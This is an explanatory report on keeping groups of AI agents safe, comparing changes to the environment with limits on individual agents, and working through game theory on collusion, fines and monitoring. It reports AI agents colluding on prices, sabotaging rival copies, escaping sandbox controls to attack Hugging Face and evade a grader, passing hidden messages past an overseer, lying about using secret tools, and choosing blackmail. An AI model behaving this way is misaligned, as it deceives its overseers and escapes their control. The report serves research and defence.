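# Changing the environment or restricting the agent: two strategies for making groups of AI agents safe

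## Two places to intervene in a group of AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to pursue a goal and can take a series of actions without a person directing each step. A multi-agent system is a group of agents that act in the same market, codebase or network, where one agent's actions change which actions benefit the others. Such a group can cause harm even when each agent would pass a safety test alone. Researchers and AI companies have proposed two broad strategies to address this. Changing the environment means altering which agents meet, what they gain or lose by their actions, or what they can observe, while leaving each model as it is. Restricting the agent means reducing what a single agent can or will do.

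Both strategies could be applied to a pricing experiment described in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Between three and eight agents set prices as rival sellers, each paying the same wholesale price of 10 and pursuing its own profit. When the researchers gave the agents a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One agent wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors. When the researchers ran the game without a direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public board of listings.

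Someone who wanted competitive prices in this market could restrict the sellers. The company that deploys an agent could instruct it not to coordinate, the developer could train the model to refuse to discuss prices with rivals, or software could limit each agent to one price change a day. Or they could leave the agents alone and change the market by bringing in sellers that run on other models, fining sellers whose prices stay high together, or publishing rivals' prices late. Removing the private channel was a change of this kind, but it fell short because the listings board still gave the sellers enough information to coordinate.

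### Equilibrium, collusion and emergent coordination

A set of strategies is an equilibrium if no agent can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. Suppose two sellers with costs of 10 both charge 14, and customers buy from whichever is cheaper. Either seller gains by dropping to 13.99, so 14 is not an equilibrium in a single round, and the undercutting stops only when prices come close to 10. If the same sellers compete repeatedly, one can respond to an undercut with a price war, so a high price may become an equilibrium. People who favour changing the environment usually mean changing the rules so that the harmful outcome is no longer an equilibrium.

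Collusion is cooperation among agents that benefits them, or their task scores, against the interest of those they should serve or compete for. In the pricing game, the agreed price floors were explicit collusion. In tacit collusion, agents coordinate by watching each other's public behaviour, without messages or an agreement. Anthropic also counts the price matching on the listings board as collusion, but sellers in fierce competition would end up at a single price too. The height of the price would distinguish the two cases, but Anthropic does not report how far above 10 the matched prices were.

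Emergent coordination is a broader term, meaning joint behaviour that arises from interaction without a designer specifying it. It can be useful, as when Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents had a shared forum and identical prompts, and they built tools for themselves and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. But agents can also look coordinated when they are only similar. In another Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents, all running on the same model and starting at the same time, created a code branch with exactly the same name.

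### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, provides the most widely used classification of group failures. It classifies them by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate and how far the agents' objectives agree.

Miscoordination is failure among agents that share an objective. The report's example is a driving simulation. The researchers trained one model on the American convention of pulling right for an emergency vehicle and another on the Indian convention of pulling left. Together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, while untrained versions failed in 2 of 40. Each model was competent under the convention it had learned, but they lacked a shared one, so making either less capable would not have helped.

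Conflict, in the report's broad sense, covers any outcome among agents with partly different objectives in which at least one could have done better without the others doing worse. Anthropic produced an example by telling three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling any copy about the others. The copies mistook each other for saboteurs. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that killed rival processes in a loop, and disguised their own code as a competitor's. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, whereas most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. Since the setting stayed the same, the difference between models supports working on the agent. But the conflict came from contradictory instructions, and an operator who had noticed the contradiction could have prevented the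 conflict without changing the model.

Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants. Markets are the standard example, but Hammond and colleagues also worry about safety methods in which one AI system checks another, because these fail if the two cooperate. AI systems could collude by sending hidden messages. In an experiment the report describes, GPT-4 passed concealed messages to another model 26% of the time while an equally capable overseer watched. GPT-3.5 succeeded 18% of the time, and GPT-2 could not do it at all. Those models are old now, but the increase with capability is troubling. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as models improve. They don't predict the same for conflict and collusion, where the agents' objectives are at odds with the outcome people want and greater skill may make things worse.

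The same report gives a reason to look beyond the individual model. Two agents that faithfully serve people with conflicting interests can come into conflict themselves, and making the agents more faithful will not remove the cause.

### The measures, and the ones that fit neither strategy

The table sorts the main measures and applies each to the pricing game.

| Strategy | Measure | What it changes | In the pricing game |
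|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the environment | Population | How many agents meet, and how alike they are | Add sellers that run on different models |
| Changing the environment | Incentives | What an action earns or costs | Fine sellers for sustained parallel high prices |
| Changing the environment | Information flow | Who sees what, and when | Hide or delay rivals' prices |
| Restricting the agent | Capability limit | What the model, or the version users can reach, is able to do | Use a model too weak to plan over many rounds |
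| Restricting the agent | Refusal | What the model will do when asked | Train it to decline talks about price floors |
| Restricting the agent | Tools and permissions | Which actions the agent can carry out | Require human approval for price rises |
| Restricting the agent | Budget | How much time, money or computing the agent can spend | Allow one price change a day |

Population is the easiest of these to overlook. Copies of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation, so if one makes a bad decision, the others are likely to make it too. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents shared a job queue with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They all began sending requests repeatedly, up to 30 times a second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. A more varied group might have spread out its requests, though the experiment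 did not test that.

Researchers were designing rules for groups of software agents long before language models. In 1995, Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz wrote about "social laws" that a designer imposes on agents to rule out bad equilibria, and a field called normative multi-agent systems grew from such work. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field's literature, which distinguishes regimentation from enforcement. Regimentation makes a forbidden act impossible, as when a marketplace rejects any price above 12. Under enforcement, the marketplace would accept the price but monitor for violations and penalize the seller, for example with a fine or suspension. The literature also uses the term meta-governance for revising the rules themselves when they fail.

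Economics has a compact way of writing this down. A mechanism, for Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, consists of a decision rule *x*, which limits or selects the possible outcomes, and a transfer rule *m*, which hands out payments and penalties. Agent *i* then receives

$$v_i = u_i(x, \theta_i) + m_i,$$

where θᵢ stands for what the agent knows and the designer does not, uᵢ for the value of the outcome to the agent, and mᵢ for the payment, negative if it is a fine. Suppose a seller earns 8 by keeping its price high along with the others and 5 by competing. A decision rule against high prices takes the 8 off the menu. A certain fine of 4 leaves it there but cuts it to 4, and competing pays better. If the marketplace detects only half the cases, however, the expected fine is 2, the high price yields 6, and collusion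 pays again. Enforcement therefore stands or falls with detection, which Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call a persistent bottleneck in the older literature. Regimentation has a different weakness. The designer must know in advance which acts to block, and a cap of 12 would also stop an honest seller whose costs had gone up.

Several common measures don't fit neatly into either strategy. One is the enforced permission, in which software outside the model checks the agent's actions and blocks those that a rule forbids. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, Abdullah X (2026) studies such rules in a workflow where an agent at one organisation holds a confidential file and a specialist at another organisation would do the job better. A written instruction is meant to keep the agent from proposing the transfer, while a software guard lets the agent propose it and then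 blocks it. Abdullah X therefore counts attempted and realised violations separately, and shows that a detailed written rule and a well-built guard can each bring realised violations to zero, although agents under the guard keep attempting the transfer. This report treats the guard as a mixed case because it leaves the model unchanged, as an environmental change does, but restricts what one particular agent can do.

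A sandbox, a closed computing environment for running an agent, also combines the two strategies. It restricts the agent inside by withholding tools, and it changes the environment by cutting the flow of information to agents elsewhere. Both effects end if the agent gets out. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, models in an internal security evaluation got around the controls meant to isolate them, communicated through unauthorised channels and broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

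System prompts, the standing instructions an operator gives a model, can belong to either strategy depending on what they contain. An operator who only forbids collusion is relying on the model to restrict itself, and nothing happens if it does not. The operator could instead announce a fine for collusion, perhaps in similar wording, and this would describe the agent's environment as long as someone actually collects the fine.

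Trained dispositions, meaning what a model tends to want or choose as a result of training, are the hardest to classify. A trained refusal is clearly a restriction, but training can also incline a model to share, keep agreements or warn others, and such an agent may do more than before. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) distinguishes cooperation that serves the agent's own payoff from cooperation that arises because the agent values how others fare. An agent that shares only to gain future favours will stop when the favours stop, while one that values the other's gain may carry on. While the favours continue, an observer cannot tell the two agents apart, so the paper proposes evaluations that vary the conditions until behaviour reveals the source. The difference matters when choosing between the strategies, because good behaviour that comes from the incentives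 will not continue when the model is moved to a market with different ones.

### Who argues for which emphasis

Graber (2026) states the choice most plainly in *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety*, a mathematical study of the Hugging Face attack: developers can intervene on the agent or on "the game". Intervening on the agent requires the developer to know, or reliably control, what the agent will want. This is even harder in a large population, because the group may behave in ways that the developer did not train into any individual agent. Intervening on the game treats the agents' characteristics as partly unknown and looks for rules under which the feared outcome is not an equilibrium. In Graber's model, there is a threshold of belief below which no agent attacks, whatever values describe the agents. This guarantee covers only agents that weigh gains and losses in the way Graber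 assumes, and many agents that could be built would not. Graber presents the result as a demonstration that the method is feasible and does not claim that it succeeds in general.

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), a group mostly at the Icaro Lab and Sapienza University of Rome, go further in *Institutional AI*. They doubt that training can secure good behaviour once a model has goals of its own that differ from its developer's. They point to simulations in which models chose blackmail or deception while acknowledging that this broke the rules they had been given. They want researchers to ask which environments make compliance an agent's best response, and to worry less about which prompts or training methods produce compliant answers. In the group's companion paper, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call this a move from "agent-space" to "institution-space". Aligning many separate sets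 of preferences looks intractable to them, whereas a designer can write, inspect and revise one public set of rules. In their market experiment, sanctions reduced collusion, while a written ban had no reliable effect. This approach does simplify the problem, but some of the difficulty shifts to detecting violations, as the arithmetic of the fine shows.

David Guzman Piedrahita, Zhijing Jin and colleagues take a related position in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a paper for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML. They want evaluators to test the "model-in-institution", meaning the model together with the rules and resources around it. They concentrate on sanctions but deny that agent societies need more punishment. In their view, sanctions depend on surrounding institutions to make them intelligible, legitimate, proportionate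 and reversible, and can set off cascades of punishment without those institutions.

In *Of Swarms and Sand Gods*, Séb Krier, a specialist in AI governance, argues that if a model misbehaves after release, retraining it is slow and often not worth the cost. The harness, the software around a model that supplies its instructions, tools, memory and checks, is much quicker to change, because an engineer can tighten a permission or audit more often as part of ordinary software work. Krier also expects capable models to become cheap enough that careless or malicious people will run them, which careful training at the leading companies would not prevent. Krier grants that designers can get the rules wrong too, and that institutions decay.

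AI laboratories, by contrast, have invested in the view that better training can produce agents people can trust in situations nobody foresaw. Their best evidence comes from Anthropic, which reports on its Alignment Science blog that training a model on dilemmas close to those in a safety test reduced bad behaviour on that test but not on separate measures the training had not targeted. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic sets for Claude, and on stories of AI systems behaving admirably, did improve behaviour on the separate measures. If the second result holds widely, agents can keep good dispositions in markets and codebases where no institution exists yet. But the result does not show how a model behaves among peers that profit from breaking the rules. OpenAI moved in the same direction after the Hugging Face attack. In a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in the newsletter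 thezvi, the company says it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

Theory gives the laboratories some support. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) cites a proof by Huang and colleagues about incomplete contracts, which cannot specify every situation in advance. Under such contracts, no mechanism can fully close the gap between what self-interested agents do in equilibrium and what would be best for the group, but agents that give weight to the group's welfare can close it. Huang and colleagues used a system prompt to get such agents, but *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of cooperation among language models, warns that the effects of cooperative prompting and fine-tuning may not last under real incentives and growing capability. Much of the disagreement is about whether a trained or instructed preference for the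 common good holds when an agent would gain by acting against it.

Training agents for groups has also had unexpected effects, and a change meant to prevent one group failure can cause another. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson recounts that when Anthropic trained Claude to resist adversarial agents, the model began to lie, form cartels and withhold refunds in a simulated business contest. The behaviour disappeared when the company dropped the training. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrating agent helped make them defer to other agents in the Hugging Face attack.

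### Complementary strategies that still compete

Almost everyone in this debate supports using both strategies. Graber calls work on the game complementary to work on the agent, Pierucci and colleagues say their approach complements training on human feedback, and Krier calls model alignment "necessary, but arguably insufficient". Anthropic, which trains models itself, concludes from its own experiments that neither greater intelligence nor the alignment of individual agents produces coordination. It calls for both settings that instil better dispositions and redesigned social systems. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) calls for aligned agents and for institutions that govern how they cooperate.

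The two strategies still compete, first of all for money and attention. An engineer who is building an audit system has less time to improve the training data. Most of the effort so far has gone into the individual model. Hammond and colleagues observe that most safety research concerns a single system and that companies develop and test their models in isolation. In August 2026, Anderson found almost no tests of groups in the reports that developers publish with new models. The exceptions were the simulated business contest and some basic tests for Anthropic's Opus 5.

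The two strategies also compete over where the law should place responsibility. A developer can answer for how it trained a model, but only a market's operator can change the market's fines or decide what its sellers see. A law that places the whole duty on one of them gives the other little reason to act. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* argues that current frameworks are not equipped for the risks of a whole system in which agents from several developers and operators interact.

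The strategies compete most directly inside a safety case, the structured argument by which a developer shows that a system is safe enough to use. Some safety cases rely on evidence that today's models do not pursue a hidden goal consistently from one context to the next. Anderson objects that such a case fails if misbehaviour spreads from agent to agent within a single context, because a whole group can then start misbehaving at once although no member had a lasting hidden goal. A developer who relies on permissions and monitors has to show that these hold against agents that keep trying to get past them, and perhaps against several trying together. Abdullah X's separate count of attempts is useful here because a record of zero violations may mean that the agents never tried or that a guard stopped them every time, and a developer who removes the guard needs to know which.

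## Game theory: how rules, numbers and information decide whether agents collude

People who favour changing the environment believe good rules can prevent collusion even among agents whose motives nobody knows. Their reasoning comes from the theory of repeated games, in which the same players meet many times and can respond to what the others did in earlier rounds.

### When sellers can keep a price high

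Suppose *n* sellers have the same costs and offer the same product, so customers buy from whichever is cheapest. If they all charge the monopoly price, they earn a total profit of *M* per round, or *M/n* each. A seller that undercuts the others by a cent takes every customer and almost all of *M*, but only for one round, because the others then cut their prices to cost and nobody makes a profit again.

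Whether undercutting pays depends on how much the seller cares about later rounds. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives to the next round's profit compared with this round's. Profit two rounds away then has weight δ², and so on. A low δ can reflect impatience or a high chance that the market will close. Keeping the price high for good is worth

$$\frac{M}{n}\,(1+\delta+\delta^2+\dots)=\frac{M}{n(1-\delta)},$$

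and undercutting is worth *M*. The seller therefore keeps the price high if

$$\delta \ge 1-\frac{1}{n}.$$

For three sellers, the threshold is 0.667. A designer who wants to break up their cartel can raise the threshold above the sellers' δ or lower their δ below it. Changes to the environment mostly raise the threshold.

| Change to the three-seller market | Condition for keeping the price high | Lowest δ that meets it |
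|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 ≥ 1 − δ | 0.667 |
| Eight sellers instead of three | 1/8 ≥ 1 − δ | 0.875 |
| Rivals notice undercutting only after three rounds | 1/3 ≥ 1 − δ³ | 0.874 |
| Expected fine of 0.2*M* for each colluder in each round | 1/3 − 0.2 ≥ 1 − δ | 0.867 |

Adding sellers works because it shrinks each one's share of the profit without changing the gain from undercutting. The delay lets an undercutter keep *M* for three rounds, so undercutting is worth *M*(1 + δ + δ²). The fine leaves each colluder with 0.133*M* a round, but a seller that undercuts doesn't pay it. Any one of these changes would break up a cartel whose members have a δ of 0.8, but none would be enough alone at 0.9. Combining eight sellers with the three-round delay would be enough, because it raises the threshold to 0.956.

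The delay is harder to arrange than it looks, because in this market a seller whose rival undercuts it loses all its customers and will guess why without seeing the rival's price. Hiding prices helps only where sales also rise and fall for other reasons. The fine is also less effective if the marketplace imposes it on the seller that has just undercut, because that seller's price is still high. Undercutting then earns only 0.8*M* and the threshold drops to 0.833. Competition authorities avoid this problem by being lenient towards a firm that breaks with the cartel, and *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) includes leniency and whistleblowing among the human measures that might carry over to AI agents.

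The basic condition does not depend on *M*, so a price cap that halves the cartel's profit makes the cartel less harmful but no less stable.

Restricting an agent can mean lowering its δ. An agent that considers only the current round has a δ of zero and always undercuts. One that counts a fixed number of rounds equally, and ignores all later ones, must look at least *n* rounds ahead for colluding to be worthwhile. Limiting memory can also prevent collusion, because a seller can't punish undercutting it doesn't remember. If all the sellers lose their record of past prices with probability *w* after each round, the condition for collusion becomes δ(1 − *w*) ≥ 1 − 1/*n*. With three sellers and a δ of 0.9, a 30% chance of a wipe lowers the left side to 0.63, below the required 0.67, so the cartel fails. The condition is the same if the sellers start colluding again after every wipe, because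 a wipe then also ends any punishment early. But wiping an agent's memory does little if the marketplace publishes past prices, because the agent can read them again.

### Why possible collusion may not happen

A δ above the threshold makes the high price an equilibrium, but charging cost in every round is an equilibrium at any δ, because a seller whose rivals all charge cost gains nothing by charging more. The condition doesn't determine which of these the agents will reach. If δ is below the threshold, no threat can sustain the high price, at least among sellers that weigh profits in this way. The threat in the example is the harshest available, since a seller can always avoid a loss by staying out of the market.

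How agents learn partly determines which equilibrium they reach. Calvano and colleagues found that sellers using Q-learning, in which an agent keeps updating its estimate of each action's long-run payoff, began to collude without being told to. Fish and colleagues later found the same with commercial language models. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, prove that collusion can also arise among agents that minimise external regret, meaning that no single fixed price would have earned them much more over the whole history. But they also prove that a large class of learners never collude in such markets. These learners almost never set a price if some other price would do better whatever their rivals do. Once those prices are ruled out, other prices become inferior in the same way and are ruled out too, which eventually eliminates the collusive ones.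 The class includes agents that meet the stricter standard of minimising internal regret, meaning that they could not have earned much more by replacing one of their prices with another every time they used it.

The same market can produce a cartel with one learning rule and competition with another. A designer who doesn't know how the agents learn can still target the threat of punishment that sustains collusion. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) models collusion among Q-learners as a high-price path and a punishment path for each seller that leaves it, and looks for interventions that prevent learning from settling on the high-price path. If they succeed, an outside party such as the customers ends up no worse off than in the competitive equilibrium. This guarantee assumes that learning eventually settles, and it covers Q-learning, which is not how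 a language model chooses a price.

### Defining collusion by who gains and who loses

A marketplace needs a definition of collusion before it can fine sellers for colluding. In a review of the economics of collusion, Chassang and Ortner point out that game theory, industrial economics and law use related but different definitions, which makes discussion between the fields delicate.

*Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2023 workshop paper by Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, proposed a general definition of collusion for learning agents. People usually think of collusion as a secret, intentional agreement that benefits the parties and harms someone else. The paper's definition keeps only the benefit and the harm. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the definition leaves out secrecy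 because open collusion does the same harm, and intention because Foxabbott and colleagues did not want to assume that artificial systems have intentions.

That leaves a comparison of payoffs. Let *s* be the strategies that all the agents follow in some baseline, *s′* an alternative, and *Uᵢ* the total payoff that agent *i* can expect. The alternative is weakly collusive, for a group *C* of at least two colluders against a separate group *V* of victims, if

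$$U_j(s')>U_j(s)\ \text{ for every } j \in C, \qquad U_i(s')<U_i(s)\ \text{ for every } i \in V.$$

A weakly collusive outcome is also strongly collusive if *s* and *s′* are both equilibria. If the baseline in the three-seller market is pricing at cost and the customers are the victims, the monopoly price is weakly collusive at any δ, because the sellers gain and the customers lose. It is strongly collusive only if δ is at least 0.667.

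*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) applies the weak version to a four-player card game in which players bluff about their cards and can challenge the player before them. Two of the agents could use a secret channel. With it, their challenge rate fell from 0.976 to 0.307, and they let each other's bluffs pass. A colluder's average score rose from 10.33 to 31.80, while the victims' average fell from 3.89 to 3.06. The paper does not test for strong collusion, since language models need not play equilibrium strategies.

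The weak definition is too broad, however. If three sellers share a monopoly profit and two of them undercut the third, those two earn more and the third earns less. The definition counts those two as colluders, although customers want the price cut. Requiring collusion to be an equilibrium would usually exclude such cases, but then the investigator has to know every agent's payoffs well enough to check for one.

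Rose and colleagues object to relying on payoffs. Nobody knows whether a language model has consistent preferences, and in the Hugging Face attack the victim was a company outside the group and the attackers did not clearly benefit. They instead call a group collusive if its members have communicated and then take actions that an outside party, such as the platform operator, regards as harmful. Communication can include watching each other's past actions. This definition is easier to apply, but the operator has to know beforehand which actions to call harmful.

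### How large a fine has to be

For Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, the question is whether an agent's surroundings give it an incentive to comply. A sanction does so when

$$pS \ge \Delta\pi,$$

where Δπ is the extra profit from breaking the rule, *S* the size of the sanction, and *p* the probability that the authority detects the violation and actually imposes the sanction. If collusion earns a seller 3 more per round and the marketplace punishes half the cases, the fine must be at least 6. If it punishes one case in ten, the fine must be 30.

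This condition may be stricter than is needed to break up a cartel. The three sellers earn nothing when they compete, so Δπ is *M*/3, and an expected fine of 0.2*M* is too small to meet the condition. But the same fine raised the threshold to 0.867, which is enough to break up the cartel if the sellers' δ is below that. When *pS* reaches *M*/3, the threshold reaches 1 and the cartel fails however patient the sellers are. A designer who doesn't know the sellers' δ therefore needs an expected fine of *M*/3.

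The fine must be larger still if the authority makes mistakes. If it fines innocent sellers with probability *q*, complying no longer fully protects a seller, and the condition becomes (*p* − *q*)*S* ≥ Δπ. With a *p* of 0.5 and a *q* of 0.2, the fine in the example must be 10 instead of 6. Such mistakes will matter in any market where fierce competition also produces matching prices.

*p* is the hardest number to find. An authority can count the violations it catches but not the ones it misses, so it can't calculate the rate from its own records. Researchers can measure detection in experiments where they know who colluded, but the result depends heavily on what the monitor looks for. In one of the environments that Rose and colleagues studied, agents openly mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. A monitor that relied on such statements would have a *p* below 0.01,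 and the fine for a gain of 3 would have to be about 344.

Reading the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes while producing its output, worked much better. In a blackjack game where agents covertly signalled to each other, the best methods scored between 0.99 and 1.00, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The methods transferred only partly to collusion that arose without instructions, which is the kind a marketplace would most need to catch. A marketplace would also need access to the internals of its sellers' models, which developers of closed models do not usually give to outsiders.

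Agents can also change *p* by hiding what they do. In the secret-tools study, researchers asked agents whether they had accepted a tool for secret communication. Claude Sonnet 5 never denied accepting it when the observer could check the record, but denied it every time when the observer would see only the agent's own report, whether or not admitting it carried a penalty. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes did the same, while Claude Opus 5 never did. The task was simulated, but the result gives a marketplace good reason to rely on its own logs rather than sellers' own reports.

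*S* is also limited. A fine can't take more than the seller has, and it does little to deter a seller that can close its account and return under a new name. Agents respond to what they believe *p* to be, so even an excellent monitor won't deter an agent that doesn't know about it.

### Numbers, diversity and isolation

The threshold treats all sellers as identical. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, argued that differences between AI systems can do much to prevent collusion. Drexler was answering the worry that if we use AI systems far more capable than people to check one another, they will cooperate to deceive us.

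In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, an essay adapted from that report, Drexler lists conditions that make collusion easy: the actors are few and similar, communicate freely, meet repeatedly, can see each other's actions, and all know this. Collusion is also easier if the scheme survives when some of them refuse to take part. Drexler proposes creating the opposite conditions. Several different systems propose answers, and different critics look for faults in them. Messages can pass only through a few channels, and each system handles each problem without a memory of earlier ones. In repeated-game terms, removing this memory sets δ to zero.

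Drexler emphasizes schemes that fail unless everyone joins, which the pricing model leaves out. Suppose eight critics examine a deceptive answer and each has a 90% chance of keeping quiet. If they decide independently, the chance that all eight keep quiet is 0.9⁸, or 43%, but if they are copies that always decide alike, it stays at 90% however many copies are added. The secret-tools study found a related effect, in which a secret tool worked only if the chosen partner also agreed, so a single model that refused blocked most of the alliances the other models sought.

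Critics reply that highly capable systems with something to gain from cooperating will find ways to do it that their designers did not foresee. The systems might not even need to exchange messages if each can predict how the others reason. Drexler thinks the claim that such systems will inevitably collude is ill-founded, and it does seem too strong, since an AI critic that gains by exposing a deception has a reason to expose it. But the critics have a good point about small groups of similar models, and models from separate companies may be more similar than they appear.

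Drexler's argument is also about systems that answer questions. A company can reset such a system for every question and isolate it from the others. Sellers in a market have to meet repeatedly and see at least some prices, and they are much less useful without memory. A marketplace operator can follow the advice about the number and diversity of agents, but probably not most of the advice about isolating them.

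### A threshold for a crowd of agents

Graber studies a large crowd of agents rather than a cartel. In the July 2026 attack, hundreds of agents in an OpenAI evaluation already had a way to produce the answers they needed, but anticipated that the grader might check how they had got them. Many attacked Hugging Face to find information about the grader or a way around the check. Graber describes them with a mean field game, a mathematical model in which a very large number of small players each respond to the crowd as a whole rather than to particular opponents.

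Let *b* be an agent's belief, as a probability, that the grader checks where answers came from, and let a passing score be worth 1. An agent that does nothing expects 1 − *b*, since it passes only if there is no check. By attacking, it may manage to alter the evidence against itself, which happens at a rate ψ and adds *b* to its expected score. Attackers may also find a method that works for everyone. Each attacker adds *a* to the rate of that discovery, *N* agents would benefit, and the agent gives their benefit a weight of ε. Finally, the agent may get caught and lose the 1 − *b* it had. It expects this to happen at a rate η. Attacking is worthwhile at a given moment if

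$$b\,(\psi+\varepsilon a N) > (1-b)\,\eta.$$

The left side is the belief in a check multiplied by what attackers can do about it, and the right side is the belief that there is no check multiplied by the perceived danger. Setting the two sides equal, with *N* at its highest value, gives the threshold

$$b^{*}=\frac{\eta}{\eta+\psi+\varepsilon a N_{\max}}.$$

If the agents' belief is no higher than *b\**, nobody attacks, and Graber proves that this is the only equilibrium. With the illustrative values η = 0.5, ψ = 0.2 and εa*N*ₘₐₓ = 0.3, the threshold *b\** is 0.5. Doubling the danger, η, raises it to 0.667, and so does halving both ψ and εa*N*ₘₐₓ, the terms that describe what attackers can do to the evidence.

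The formula holds for any agents of the kind Graber describes, but a designer can't calculate the threshold without knowing the agents' traits. In two cases the designer doesn't have to calculate it. First, if the agents are certain that nobody checks, *b* is zero and no agent attacks, whatever the other values are. The drawback is that the agents know they can cheat on the evaluation. Second, if attackers cannot alter the record, alone or together, ψ and *a* are both zero. Then no agent attacks at any belief short of certainty, as long as it sees some danger in attacking. Graber recommends using a record that attackers cannot alter, but admits that this result is close to true by definition, because altering the record is the only thing an attack can achieve in the model.

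The same inequality implies that the more firmly agents believe in a check, the more they stand to gain by tampering with the evidence. In Graber's simulations with an invented population, no agents tampered at a belief of 0.20, about two thirds did at 0.28, and all did at 0.40. At a belief of 0.40, raising the perceived danger of tampering from 0.5 to 1 stopped it entirely. One way to do this is to plant decoy passwords that no honest task requires and that set off an alarm when an agent uses them.

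The model can't generate the discoveries that drove the real attack. Graber first assumed that the crowd would make discoveries at a rate proportional to the number of agents searching. This got the timing wrong, because a few coordinating agents and their helpers had made the discoveries, and averaging over the crowd hides them. Graber then took the times of six discoveries from the record and gave the agents a range of beliefs, and one version matched five of the six features it had to reproduce. This most successful account of the attack's growth is hardly a game, because its agents don't affect each other at all. They hold different beliefs and react to the same news.

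A single incident can't test the theory much further. Nobody measured the agents' beliefs, and the published data give times but not reasons. About one run in five ended within the same fifteen minutes, probably because something outside the agents stopped those runs, so the data can't test predictions about how an agent's remaining time affects its choice. Most importantly, nobody ran the same agents with an unalterable record or a credible alarm for comparison, so the recommended measures rest on the theorem and not on the fit to the data.

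### Whether the designer can ignore what the agents want

A weaker form of the claim still holds. A designer often needs to know only an upper bound on what the agents could gain. No seller can gain more than *M* in a round by breaking the rules, so an authority that is sure of catching half the violations can set the fine at 2*M* without finding out what each seller wants. But this still assumes that sellers care only about their own profit.

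Suppose instead that each seller gives its rivals' profits a weight *v*, as copies of one model might. Undercutting now hurts sellers it cares about, so the threshold falls to (1 − *v*)(1 − 1/*n*). With a *v* of 0.5, eight sellers can keep the price high at a δ of 0.44, while three selfish sellers need 0.667. The five sellers the designer added therefore don't offset the sellers' regard for each other. Graber's model includes such regard, as ε, but leaves out any reward from the attack itself. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 25 were acting on an assignment from another agent. If an agent values carrying out an assignment, it may attack even when it can't alter the record.

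The designer also needs to know what the agents can observe. The delay in the pricing game fails if sellers can infer a price cut from their own sales, and isolation fails if agents can communicate through a channel that nobody noticed. The agents' beliefs are even harder to know, because they can change while the rules stay the same. Graber notes that agents that watch others attack for days without consequence will see less danger in attacking. If they stop seeing any danger, even an unalterable record only leaves them indifferent between attacking and waiting.

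Language models may not respond to payoffs as consistently as these theories require, so a designer may not be able to predict collusion from payoffs alone. In the secret-tools study, GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the secret channel in 6% of trials when the offer described it as unfair and in all trials when the wording was neutral, although the channel and the rewards were the same. Claude Sonnet 5 always accepted the neutral offer when no outside evaluator was mentioned, and always refused when the researchers mentioned one, even when they told it that the evaluator could not see its decision.

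Measures that make the harmful act impossible or useless, such as a record that no agent can reach, depend least on the agents' motives. But they require the designer to know what the agents can do. In the Hugging Face attack, each of the six discoveries gave attackers a new way to reach things that OpenAI had meant to keep from them.

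## What limits on a single model do to a group

An agent with no skill at breaking into computer systems would not have made those discoveries, regardless of what it believed about the grader or how little it feared getting caught. This is the main attraction of restricting the agent. A missing capability is missing in every setting, including those nobody has thought of, while a fine or an unalterable record protects only the market or network where it is in place. The developer also doesn't have to estimate what the agent could gain, how patient it is or how often a monitor would catch it.

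All this assumes that the model lacks the capability, but the best-known limits of late 2026 leave the capability in the model and restrict who can use it.

### One model with two levels of access

A developer can try to keep a capability out of a model, for example by removing material about it from the training data. It can also train the model to refuse, or put a check between the user and the model. Anthropic uses such a check for its most capable models. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Organisations that work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

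The safeguards include classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. When a classifier flags a request to Fable, a less capable model usually answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* names Opus 4.8 as the substitute for cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 for biology requests.

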